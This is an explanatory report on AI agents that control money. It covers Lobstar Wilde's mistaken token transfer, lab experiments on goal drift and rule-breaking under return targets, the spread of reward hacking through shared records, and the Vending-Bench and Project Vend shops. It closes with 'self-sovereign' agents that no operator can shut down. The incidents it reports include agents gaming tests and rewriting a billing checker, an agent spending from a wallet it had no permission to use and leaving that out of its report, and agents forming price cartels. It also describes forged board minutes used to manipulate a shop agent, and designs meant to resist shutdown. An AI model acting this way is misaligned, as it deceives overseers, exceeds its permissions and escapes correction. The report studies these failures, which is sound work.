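The costly mistake came from a different part of the agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps the current conversation, a set of files on disk, and an index for searching those files. The files remain after a session ends, but a new session starts without the earlier conversation. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to a file, then summarises the older part.

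A malformed message entered the conversation, containing a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request that included the conversation. OpenClaw could not fix this by summarising the conversation, because writing a summary also requires a request to the model. The step that should have saved important facts never ran. When Pash checked on the agent, it had been inactive for more than six hours.

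He started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading their old conversations. It soon recovered its personality, its interests and its habit of paying beggars, but it didn't know that its wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. The agent had learned this while working and had never saved it to a file.

A user on X then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook its whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all. HodlFM (2026) gives the amount as 52.4 million tokens and the time as 16:32 UTC on Sunday 22 February. At the market price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the transfer was nearly 1,500 times too large. Comparing the balances before and after the purchase would have revealed the error.

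The change that mattered was the reset, which Pash made himself. He was entitled to make it and had no other way to revive the agent. He knew the reset would erase the conversation, but he missed that the conversation held the agent's only record of its holdings. Nobody else could have known this, although anyone could see the holdings on the blockchain. He could have had the agent look up its balance before letting it spend again.

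Others explained the payment differently. An X user called Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the units wrong by a factor of a thousand. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that mistake had produced the agent's exact balance. The agent blamed its poor arithmetic, according to CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request*. Of these explanations, only Pash's accounts for why the agent sent exactly what it had, but it depends on transcripts he holds.

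Some observers suspected a publicity stunt. Trading in LOBSTAR paid fees to the agent's wallet, and the incident made the token famous. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of that weekend, up from $50,000 three days earlier. The gain gave him a motive, but an honest mistake would have had the same result, and nobody has produced evidence that he staged the incident.

### Why $450,000 of tokens raised only $40,000

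The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000. Estimates of what the agent lost are far higher.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | The value in the agent's own post about the mistake |
| $441,788 | The tokens at the market price when the agent sent them, according to HodlFM |
| $450,000 | Pash's round figure |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient reportedly raised |
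| Almost $550,000 | The same number of tokens at a later price, according to SolanaFloor |

All of these figures except the $40,000 are paper values, meaning the latest trade price multiplied by the number of tokens. They do not account for how a large sale would move the price. ForkLog also used the lower figure of $250,000. The price was moving quickly, so honest estimates made at different moments could easily differ.

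LOBSTAR traded mainly against a pool, a smart contract that holds both LOBSTAR and SOL and exchanges one for the other. Such pools commonly set their prices by keeping a product constant:

tokens in the pool × money in the pool = constant.

CryptoRank puts the pool at about $300,000. If half of this was SOL and half was LOBSTAR, then at $0.0084 a token the pool held $150,000 of SOL and 17.8 million LOBSTAR. Selling another 52.4 million tokens to the pool raises its LOBSTAR holding to 70.2 million, almost four times as many. To keep the product of the two holdings constant, the SOL must fall to about $38,000, so the seller receives $112,000. The token's price drops by about 94%. Even an unlimited supply of tokens could not have raised more than the $150,000 of SOL in the pool.

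The calculation fits the reported crash fairly well. HodlFM reported that the total value of LOBSTAR tokens fell to about $600,000, from what must have been more than $8 million. The calculation is less consistent with the recipient's $40,000. Other holders may have seen the transfer and sold before he did, leaving less money in the pool, or the pool may have been smaller than reported.

Lobstar Wilde could not have sold its tokens for $450,000 either, so the title of Pash's retrospective overstates the cost of the mistake. The tokens had also been a gift, and the money the recipient withdrew came from the pool rather than from the original $50,000. AIXBT's loss does not need to be discounted in this way, because 55.5 ETH is a tiny amount in the market for ether. The figure for Grok's wallet probably does. The attacker sold the DRB and returned USDC and ether, so the share returned depends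 on whether it is measured against the tokens' paper value or what he got for them. That may be one reason estimates range from 80% to 88%.

### Who reports these incidents

AI incident databases mostly repeat the same few posts and articles, so they offer little independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's entry on AIXBT, *Incident 1003*, relies on one press report and describes the events as alleged. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. Its entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes Lobstar Wilde's loss to a misreading of the beggar's request, but in Pash's account, the agent understood the request and misread its own balance.

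Companies that sell security products have their own reasons to favour a particular explanation of an incident. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* presents the AIXBT case as gradual manipulation of the model through biased inputs and contrasts it with ordinary break-ins, but 0rxbt described an ordinary break-in. Someone counting cases from such summaries could record the same theft under two different causes.

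Operators also can't rely on an agent to report what it has done. AIXBT's account understated its loss by almost half, and Lobstar Wilde posted that it had meant to send four dollars, when the request was for 4 SOL. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported a later case, from June 2026, in which an OpenAI research model spent tokens of little real value from a test wallet it had no permission to use. The model left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. Nobody had changed the model's rules, so a system that watched only for rule changes would have missed the unauthorized spending.

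All three main cases happened in public on X, and each involved an agent with a tradable token. Token holders have money at stake and a reason to discuss every mishap, and strange stories spread further than ordinary ones. Like the enforcement orders, these reports leave out the agents that ran without trouble, so they cannot show how often agents with wallets fail, or whether break-ins are more common than faulty memories. Companies such as Bankr could partly fill this gap by publishing how many wallets they have created and how many payments the owners later disputed.

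## Experiments in which an agent's instructions or incentives are changed

Lobstar Wilde began giving money away within days of reading a book and rewriting its identity file, and nobody can rerun those days to find out which mattered. An experimenter can run the same agent many times, change one thing in some of the runs and compare the results. The most careful experiments of this kind use simulated money, while trials with real money usually changed several things at once.

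### An aim under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a portfolio in a simulation. The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions, gave the model one aim, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received messages that encouraged the opposite, such as client complaints about poor returns and news articles praising competitors who pursued profit, but none ordered it to change its aim. Each run lasted 30 simulated quarters, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times with different messages.

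They measured drift against a run without the pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the aim without pressure − the same share under pressure.

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the aim was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it stated that the aim was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added two sentences saying that the stated aim was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

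Firmer wording helped less when the aim had to change. In another test, the prompt told the model to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary aim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares afterwards in all 240 runs. The models were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones, so an operator who checks only an agent's new trades after a rule change could miss old holdings that the agent should have sold.

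Conversation length did not seem to be the main cause of the drift, which was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

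### Editing the instructions halfway through

All four of those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the simulation with newer models, ten times per test. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift under the pressure that had made GPT-4o mini drift.

The researchers then asked the newer models to continue a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini kept investing in the wrong shares. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original aim. An operator could cause the same problem by upgrading an agent's model while keeping its old conversation. The effect depends on the task, though, since most of the models recovered in a second simulation where they ranked emergency-room patients.

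In one test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited its system prompt to make cutting emissions the aim and let it continue for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched if it could reason at length before acting, but its standard version and Qwen3 consistently kept pursuing profit. An operator of such an agent would see the new aim in the instructions while the agent followed the old one. The earlier conversation may not be the only reason these models kept pursuing profit, because the simulated clients also began to press for profit after the edit.

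Menon and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user's message contradicts the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Anyone who can send a message to a model that favors the user has some power to change its rules. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and no rerun with 2026 models appears to have been published.

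### Raising a target beyond what the rules allow

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) changed only the return target of a simulated portfolio agent, keeping its instructions and limits the same. One limit capped how much the agent could hold in a risky asset. The agent made decisions over 30 periods and remembered the earlier ones. In one set of runs, the target stayed fixed. In the other, it rose every ten periods until no permitted trade could meet it. The researchers tested eight models, three times each.

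No model broke the limit when its target was fixed. When the target rose, no model broke the limit in the first ten periods, but on average 87.5% of their trades broke it in the next ten. The rate in those later periods was 100% for GPT-5.4 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest rate of any model. A monitor looking for a gradual rise in violations would have reacted too late for most of the models. These rates leave out periods in which a model took no action, so they may overstate how often an agent with a rising target breaks its limit.

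In a second scenario, the agent set wages and had to keep labour costs low, but its cost target eventually fell below the legal minimum wage. Three models never paid less than the minimum, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had broken the portfolio limit in almost every trade once that scenario's target was out of reach. The other five paid less than the minimum in 47% to 100% of their decisions in the last ten periods. A model's compliance with one rule is therefore weak evidence that it will comply with another.

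An agent that refuses an improper order may still break the same rule to reach a target. In separate tests of single decisions, Ling and colleagues found that all eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the portfolio limit. When the researchers gave the models a return target instead of that request, two exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in a simulated hospital. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused an order to bill patients for more expensive treatment than they had received. When the researchers replaced the order with financial pressure, it rewrote both the billing program and the program that checked the bills.

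A harder target made less difference in *EAIR* (2026), where most agents broke the spending rule even without it. Several agents served a simulated customer and were allowed to pay up to $40 in compensation per quarter. Each could approve up to $20 without asking. Across 60 runs with ten models, average payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure. The strong version combined different wording, warnings from a manager and changes to a performance dashboard, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

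The total went over the cap in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents had each made payments within their own limits. The result is similar to what happened when the fictional charity's agent split a large invoice into parts below its payment cap, but here no single agent had to plan to exceed the cap.

### Simulated vending machines and replaced models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In one early run, in which nobody changed the agent's instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and later complained about the fees it was still being charged.

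According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. Each model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. Its score is that balance averaged over five runs. Because every model gets the same task, the results suggest what can happen when an operator upgrades an agent's model and changes nothing else.

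Newer models have mostly earned higher profits, but their conduct has not improved steadily. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average and formed a price cartel in the Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete at the same location. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 earned less and still joined some cartels, but showed none of its predecessors' deception. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. It formed price cartels in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. An operator who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would have made a rule change with large effects, even without changing the instructions.

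In July, Claude Opus 5 led the single-player ranking with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed. In the Arena, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It noted that price-fixing might break US antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements.

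These published results compare models, not instructions. If Andon Labs also ran each model with a milder prompt, such as one that asked for a profit within the law, the difference would show how much of the misconduct comes from the order to do whatever it takes. A high score also does not mean that an agent is better than simple software. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of a network of vending machines, four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program with fixed restocking rules.

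### Real shops and an invented board of directors

Andon Labs has also given agents real machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven, which had taken more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

One of the first such experiments was a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The agent that ran it, Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods below cost. For a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the operators replaced its model, rewrote its instructions, gave it new tools and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. But the changes overlapped, and the staff had grown tired of pressing for bargains, which would have helped profits even without the changes.

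Anthropic reports that after the new chief executive, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the second approval protected the shop less than it might have, as with the two signers at Drift Protocol.

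Neither agent was good at working out who had authority over the shop. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to reverse this.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. According to the Journal's article, republished by To Vima, one reporter showed Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun to the newsroom. She also produced minutes of an invented board meeting in which the board suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything in the shop became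 free.

The reporter gave the agents documents that looked as if they came from someone senior to their operator, which changed what the agents treated as their orders. She did not alter the system prompt, the code or the agents' permissions. A person in the same job could have checked the documents by phoning a director or looking up the company's registration.

It is harder to say how much of the shop's losses the documents caused. Within days of starting, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that staff had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes", according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Some of this may have happened without any forged minutes. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had accumulated more text than it could handle. The filler test by Arike and colleagues is some evidence that length alone was not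 the cause, but it used older models, and Claudius's text was full of competing requests.

Andon Labs has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of physical shops. Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, about $4,000 to $5,000, according to Distill Intelligence. Like Project Vend, these shops can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, but researchers cannot measure the effect of a single instruction in one shop with changing customers.

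### Why a few weeks of trading returns prove little

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company nof1, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that the contest publishes profits and losses but not detailed records of the settings and software around each model. A reader therefore can't tell whether a better result came from the model, its prompt or luck.

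Luck can easily be the largest cause of a difference between two agents' results. Suppose two equally good agents make unrelated bets, and each agent's holdings typically gain or lose 4% a day. After 21 days, the gap between their returns will typically be about 26 percentage points. If one agent were better by 5 points every 21 days, it would take about six years of daily results to distinguish that advantage from chance by the usual statistical standard. It would take less time if the agents made similar bets, but still far more than a few weeks.

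Barton and colleagues, whose company runs trading platforms for autonomous agents, found that groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In one pair of identical set-ups run 15 minutes apart, one gained $21 and the other lost $88. They withdrew three of their earlier findings after further checks. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in a 50-day live test that models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in another.

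An agent's behavior is easier to measure than its profitability. On Barton and colleagues' first platform, 3,505 agents traded real ether for 21 days in early 2026. Owners used sliders to set preferences such as risk and trading frequency, and wrote a strategy in words. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the company's earlier paper, explains that only the agents could choose ordinary trades. At the lowest activity setting, agents normally traded on 1.51% of their turns. When the written strategy insisted on more trading, they traded on 3.95%, so the text had an effect, but the slider still limited how often they traded.

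On the company's second platform, which used mostly simulated money, the written strategy often overrode the same slider. An owner who turned the slider down might have expected the agent to trade less. Owners chose their own settings on both platforms, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences between owners.

Barton and colleagues consider one result clearly causal. The software showed each agent a short list that included the three tokens with the largest recent gains. Agents bought the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not on the list. A programmer who lengthened the list would alter what the agents bought without changing their instructions. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, similarly found that the software framework around a model affected trading behaviour more than the choice of model did.

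Deleting an instruction didn't always stop an agent from following it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had already deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. This is a single case, but it resembles the behavior of the models that kept pursuing profit after researchers had edited the system prompt.

### Learning from a record that a cheat was accepted

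Agents can also take their rules from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a test that contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Under their instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy the test and had to stop and report a task they could not complete. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of those working alone cheated.

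Small changes in what the agents read had large effects. In one experiment, Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. The sentence was true, and cheating was still banned. Of the 68 agents that read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that did not read it. Unlike the first group, the second worked in teams, but that probably does not explain the difference, because lone agents that did not read the sentence cheated about as rarely.

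Other agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. They could still learn a working method from the cheat, however it was labelled. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat, when 20% of agents cheated despite the warning, than after the cheat was marked as accepted, when 82% did.

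The habit of cheating could carry over to a new task. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, which suggests that resetting an agent may weaken the habit.

None of these agents handled money. Payment agents that share a log might behave similarly if the log recorded a split invoice as "approved", but nobody has tested that. Every task also contained a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

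### How large the effects are

| Source | Change | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With the change | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Two firmer sentences in the prompt | Drift score, profit aim | 0.51 to 0.93 | Near 0 | Simulated |
| Ling and colleagues | A return target that no permitted trade can meet | Trades over the limit, periods 11 to 20 | 0% | 87.5% | Simulated |
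| *EAIR* | Stronger pressure to meet targets | Average compensation paid | $62.83 | $71.96 | Simulated |
| Vaid | One accepted cheat in view, GPT-5.6 Luna | Agents that cheated | 44% | 96% | None |
| Vaid | An accepted cheat in view, Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents that cheated | 0% | 0% | None |
| Barton and colleagues | Written strategy that insists on trading | Turns with a trade | 1.51% | 3.95% | Real |

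The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked exactly. The largest increases in rule-breaking come from tests where the agent could not complete its task without breaking the rules. Many real agents can do reasonably well honestly, so the effects on them would probably be smaller. But a return target set in a good year can become impossible to meet within the rules when markets fall, even if the operator changes nothing.

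Differences between models are often as large as the effect of changing an agent's instructions or incentives. An operator therefore learns more from testing the model its agent uses, and retesting after each upgrade, than from an average across models.

The sums were also small for each agent. Owners on Barton and colleagues' first platform deposited 4,984 ETH in total, or about 1.4 ETH (then about $2,900) per agent. A wallet holding $100 million would attract attackers with far more patience and skill than newsroom staff trying to get free snacks. Simulations may also mislead because, in some transcripts, Menon and colleagues saw signs that the models had recognised a test. Nobody knows whether those models would be more or less careful with real money.

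Short tests can also miss rare failures. An agent that breaks a limit once in 1,000 decisions has a 97% chance of completing a 30-decision test without a violation. If it then makes a decision every five minutes, as the agents on that platform did, it will make 8,640 decisions in a month and break the limit about nine times.

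## Interviews and field studies of agents that no operator can override

In the experiments, an operator could rewrite an agent's instructions. Some developers are trying to build agents without such an operator. They call an agent "self-sovereign" if it holds its own private keys and no single person can shut it down or take its money. Depositors would not have to trust an operator with such an agent.

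*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) sorts agents into four levels. At the first level, a person pays for everything and can switch the agent off. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but depends on one host. At the third, it can restart on other machines, and at the fourth, it can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. Qu and colleagues think agents could reach the fourth level soon because wallets, rented computers and capable models already exist, but they know of none that has.

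### How an agent could run without an operator

The agent's program runs inside a TEE, the sealed part of a processor, and creates its private key there, so no person sees the key. If the key existed on only one machine and the processor broke, the money would be permanently inaccessible. A key service can prevent this. It requests an attestation, checks that the program is on a list of approved versions, and only then supplies the key.

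The agent also has to pay for its computer. On some marketplaces, people rent out their machines for cryptocurrency, and a customer needs no central authority's permission. Phala Network rents out TEEs in this way. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can support itself if

expected income ≥ model calls + other tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Suppose an agent earns $33 on an average day. It spends $18 on model calls, $3 on other tools, $6 on a server, $1 on fees and $2 on failed attempts, which leaves a surplus of $3. With $300 in reserve, it would run out of money after ten days without income. Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents earned more than they cost on some tasks, but those benchmarks mostly test one task at a time. A real business also has to find customers and cope with being banned from a platform or losing a source of income.

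To change hosts, the agent rents another machine and starts the same program there. The new copy identifies itself to the key service, receives the key and loads the agent's saved memory. The money stays at the same blockchain address. However, in tests that Allen and colleagues cite, models could copy themselves on one machine but could not complete the whole process of setting up elsewhere, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Those tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

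### What people can still change

A TEE protects the program from the owner of the machine it runs on. Other people keep some power over the agent.

| What the agent depends on | Who can change it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program version | Whoever controls the key service's list | Approve a version that sends the money elsewhere |
| The language model | The company that supplies it | Close the agent's account or withdraw the model |
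| The processor | The chip maker | Vouch for a false program, if it kept a copy of the signing key |
| The server | The machine's owner | Switch it off |
| The blockchain | The people who run its computers, acting together | Adopt new rules that move the agent's money |
| Dollar-pegged tokens | Their issuer | Freeze them |

The list of approved versions matters most to a depositor. For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed a developer whose agent posts on social media from inside a TEE, using accounts the developer cannot open. The developer's company offers a key service that lets customers choose one key holder, a multisig or the members of a DAO to govern updates. With one key holder, the agent still has an operator. A list that nobody can change also prevents repairs to the program. A depositor therefore needs to know which version is running and who can approve the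 next one.

The model is a separate weakness if it runs on a company's servers, because the attestation then covers the agent's program but not the model. The company could replace the model with one that behaves differently, and experiments with simulated businesses suggest that such a replacement can matter as much as new instructions. An agent can avoid this by running a freely downloadable model inside its own TEE, but it is then limited to models it can afford to run.

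The chip maker's power is harder to check. Allen and colleagues point out that anyone relying on a TEE assumes that its creator built it as promised and did not keep a copy of the private key. The blockchain's rules can change too, though only if enough of the people who run it agree. After a large theft in 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted a change that moved the stolen ether to a contract from which its owners could withdraw it.

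### Why builders want agents without operators

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. All had experience deploying such agents, and most were developers or founders. The researchers also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS. One researcher grouped the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the results.

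The main reason builders gave was distrust of people. One said that buyers trust an agent's token more if the agent holds the keys, because no founder can then sell a large holding and crash the price. The developer with the agent in a TEE asked how else people who deposit money could know that nobody would hijack the agent. Others disliked the concentration of power in companies. Builders also gave practical reasons. An agent can carry out a group's policy at 3 a.m. without waking anyone to sign, and everyone can compare its payments on the blockchain with what the group approved.

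One participant said that AIs would not trick people the way humans do. That is a poor reason to trust an agent, since language models have formed price cartels in simulated markets and cheated on programming tests. A TEE can prove that nobody altered the program, but not that the program will behave well.

The participants disagreed about what counts as a decentralised agent. A manager at a financial software company pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them run outside the blockchain, and that people mostly interact with the agents on centralised platforms. By that standard, the wallet is almost the only independent part of many supposedly independent agents.

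Hu and colleagues found their participants mainly through personal referrals, so many of them may share the same views. They interviewed nobody as a depositor or as the victim of a failed agent. The study is good evidence of what builders hope for and worry about, but it cannot show whether depositors are safer without an operator.

### The problems builders described

Kill switches pose the clearest dilemma. One developer said that an agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is very difficult to shut down unless the designers built in a kill switch from the start. But whoever holds the switch has some of the control that the design was supposed to remove. The same developer added that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good, because another copy might start later.

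Others thought that stopping an agent would be easier than the word "sovereign" suggests. A game developer said that most of today's agents would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services. Cutting off access works only while the agent has no substitute for those services. It also stops useful payments along with harmful ones and does not correct whatever went wrong.

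Some participants proposed a compromise in which human "counsellors" could veto unusual payments, or a multisig could freeze the agent and co-sign its upgrades. The counsellors and signers would have less power than an ordinary operator, but depositors would still have to trust them not to block legitimate payments or jointly approve a bad upgrade.

Participants also disagreed about responsibility. One argued that an agent cannot be responsible because it has no intentions, and another that punishment cannot deter it because it has no body and feels no pain. A third worked on an agent for which outsiders had launched a token. That participant's team still controlled whether the agent ran, and so considered itself legally responsible for whatever the agent did.

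Hu and colleagues report that the builders had not fully foreseen many of these problems before deployment, which is worrying because the design makes later corrections difficult.

### Spore.fun: agents that had to sell a token to survive

Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two core developers.

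Each agent ran in one of Phala's TEEs and first issued its own token, whose proceeds were meant to pay for its computing. If the total value of the tokens reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring that inherited its settings, such as how often to post, with random changes. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and send its remaining money to a common treasury.

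The first two offspring were Adam and Eve. Six more followed in the next generation, then four, then one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, and its token had a total market value of $1.1 million.

The rules rewarded a high token price, which depended heavily on public excitement. A developer recalled that demand was so strong that people bought Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. Hu and Rong concluded that attention could matter more than anything in an agent's code. Because the $500,000 threshold was a market value, an agent could qualify during a brief burst of buying even if most buyers later lost money. The rules did not reward an agent for looking after the people who had paid for its computing.

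The second pressure came from "snipers", bots that watched the wallets funding each launch and bought the new tokens before ordinary buyers could. The developers then had a parent spread its money over seven possible launches and keep the one the snipers had affected least. This hurt ordinary buyers who had chosen one of the other six, and some called it a planned swindle. In the next version, the agent tested launches one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious buying, and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

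Hu and Rong describe this as rapid evolution, but the developers wrote at least the first of these defences, so it did not arise through inherited random changes. The study also covered only 13 offspring, and the market for such tokens was falling generally, so the results cannot show whether any inherited setting helped an agent survive. The study is better evidence of what the incentives rewarded than of what the agents learned.

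### Adam, Eve and the kill switch

Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after about two weeks they gave different answers to a developer who proposed letting the public help design their offspring. Adam rejected any human involvement, and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the separate experiences each agent had stored in memory. That is plausible, but a language model can also answer the same question differently by chance, and nobody appears to have checked for this by asking copies of each agent repeatedly. Tong, rather than the agents, then turned the answers into separate rules for the two families.

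The TEE kept the server's owner from altering an agent's memory, but anyone with an X account could add to it by replying to the agent, which stored every reply it received. People found they could make an agent repeat an insult by posting it many times. A developer told Hu and colleagues about a group that kept mentioning "Betty's token" until an agent believed it owned that token.

The published accounts conflict over who could stop the agents. The developer who described the false memory said that the team had added a kill switch that would make the server stop running an agent if the value of its token fell for two weeks. *Spore in the Wild* reports that the developers could end any agent at will. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) reports that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents or obtain their keys. The earlier accounts are more convincing, because one comes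 from a developer and the other from a study that interviewed the core team. The developers may have removed the switch later, but *Sovereign Agents* mentions no such change. They may also have been unable to obtain the keys even while they could stop the agents.

### Truth Terminal and Automaton

Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey, began posting on X in June 2024. Hu and colleagues describe it as independently managing its X account and wallet, and as the first AI agent to become a cryptocurrency millionaire. It asked for money in its posts and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

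Much of Truth Terminal's fortune came from other people's enthusiasm for a token called GOAT, which reached a total market value of about $1 billion. *Spore in the Wild* reports that the agent issued the token itself, but *Trustless Autonomy* and *Sovereign Agents*, which share two authors with it, credit the agent's supporters. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that someone gave the agent a wallet containing GOAT, and that its promotion then raised the value of that holding to over $1 million. The agent's holding was a tiny part of the token's total market value.

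The evidence that no person could override Truth Terminal is also weak. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide the agent's development. Trustees can manage only assets they can access, so the plan suggests that Ayrey had, or could get, practical control of the money. X could also suspend the account the agent used to attract buyers. Hu and Rong acknowledge this dependence and rank Truth Terminal as less independent than Spore.fun.

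Conway Research's Automaton has to earn its running costs, which makes it less dependent on a sponsor but doesn't change who can alter or stop it. The owner of its server, the supplier of any remote model it calls and the issuer of any dollar-pegged tokens it holds keep the powers listed in the table above. Unless its key is in a TEE, the server's owner may also be able to take its money. To become independent of all of them, an Automaton would need a protected key and a replacement for each supplier.

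### Infrastructural hardness and the search for someone responsible

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong define "infrastructural hardness" as the degree to which the systems beneath an agent resist collapse and any one party's attempts to interfere with them or shut them down. They describe six layers: cables and data centres, the internet's rules for carrying data, the blockchain, the marketplace for computers, the TEE, and the agent itself. Hardness increases if many independent machines run the agent, if the agent alone controls its keys, if changes need wide agreement, and if the agent has enough money to survive losing a supplier.

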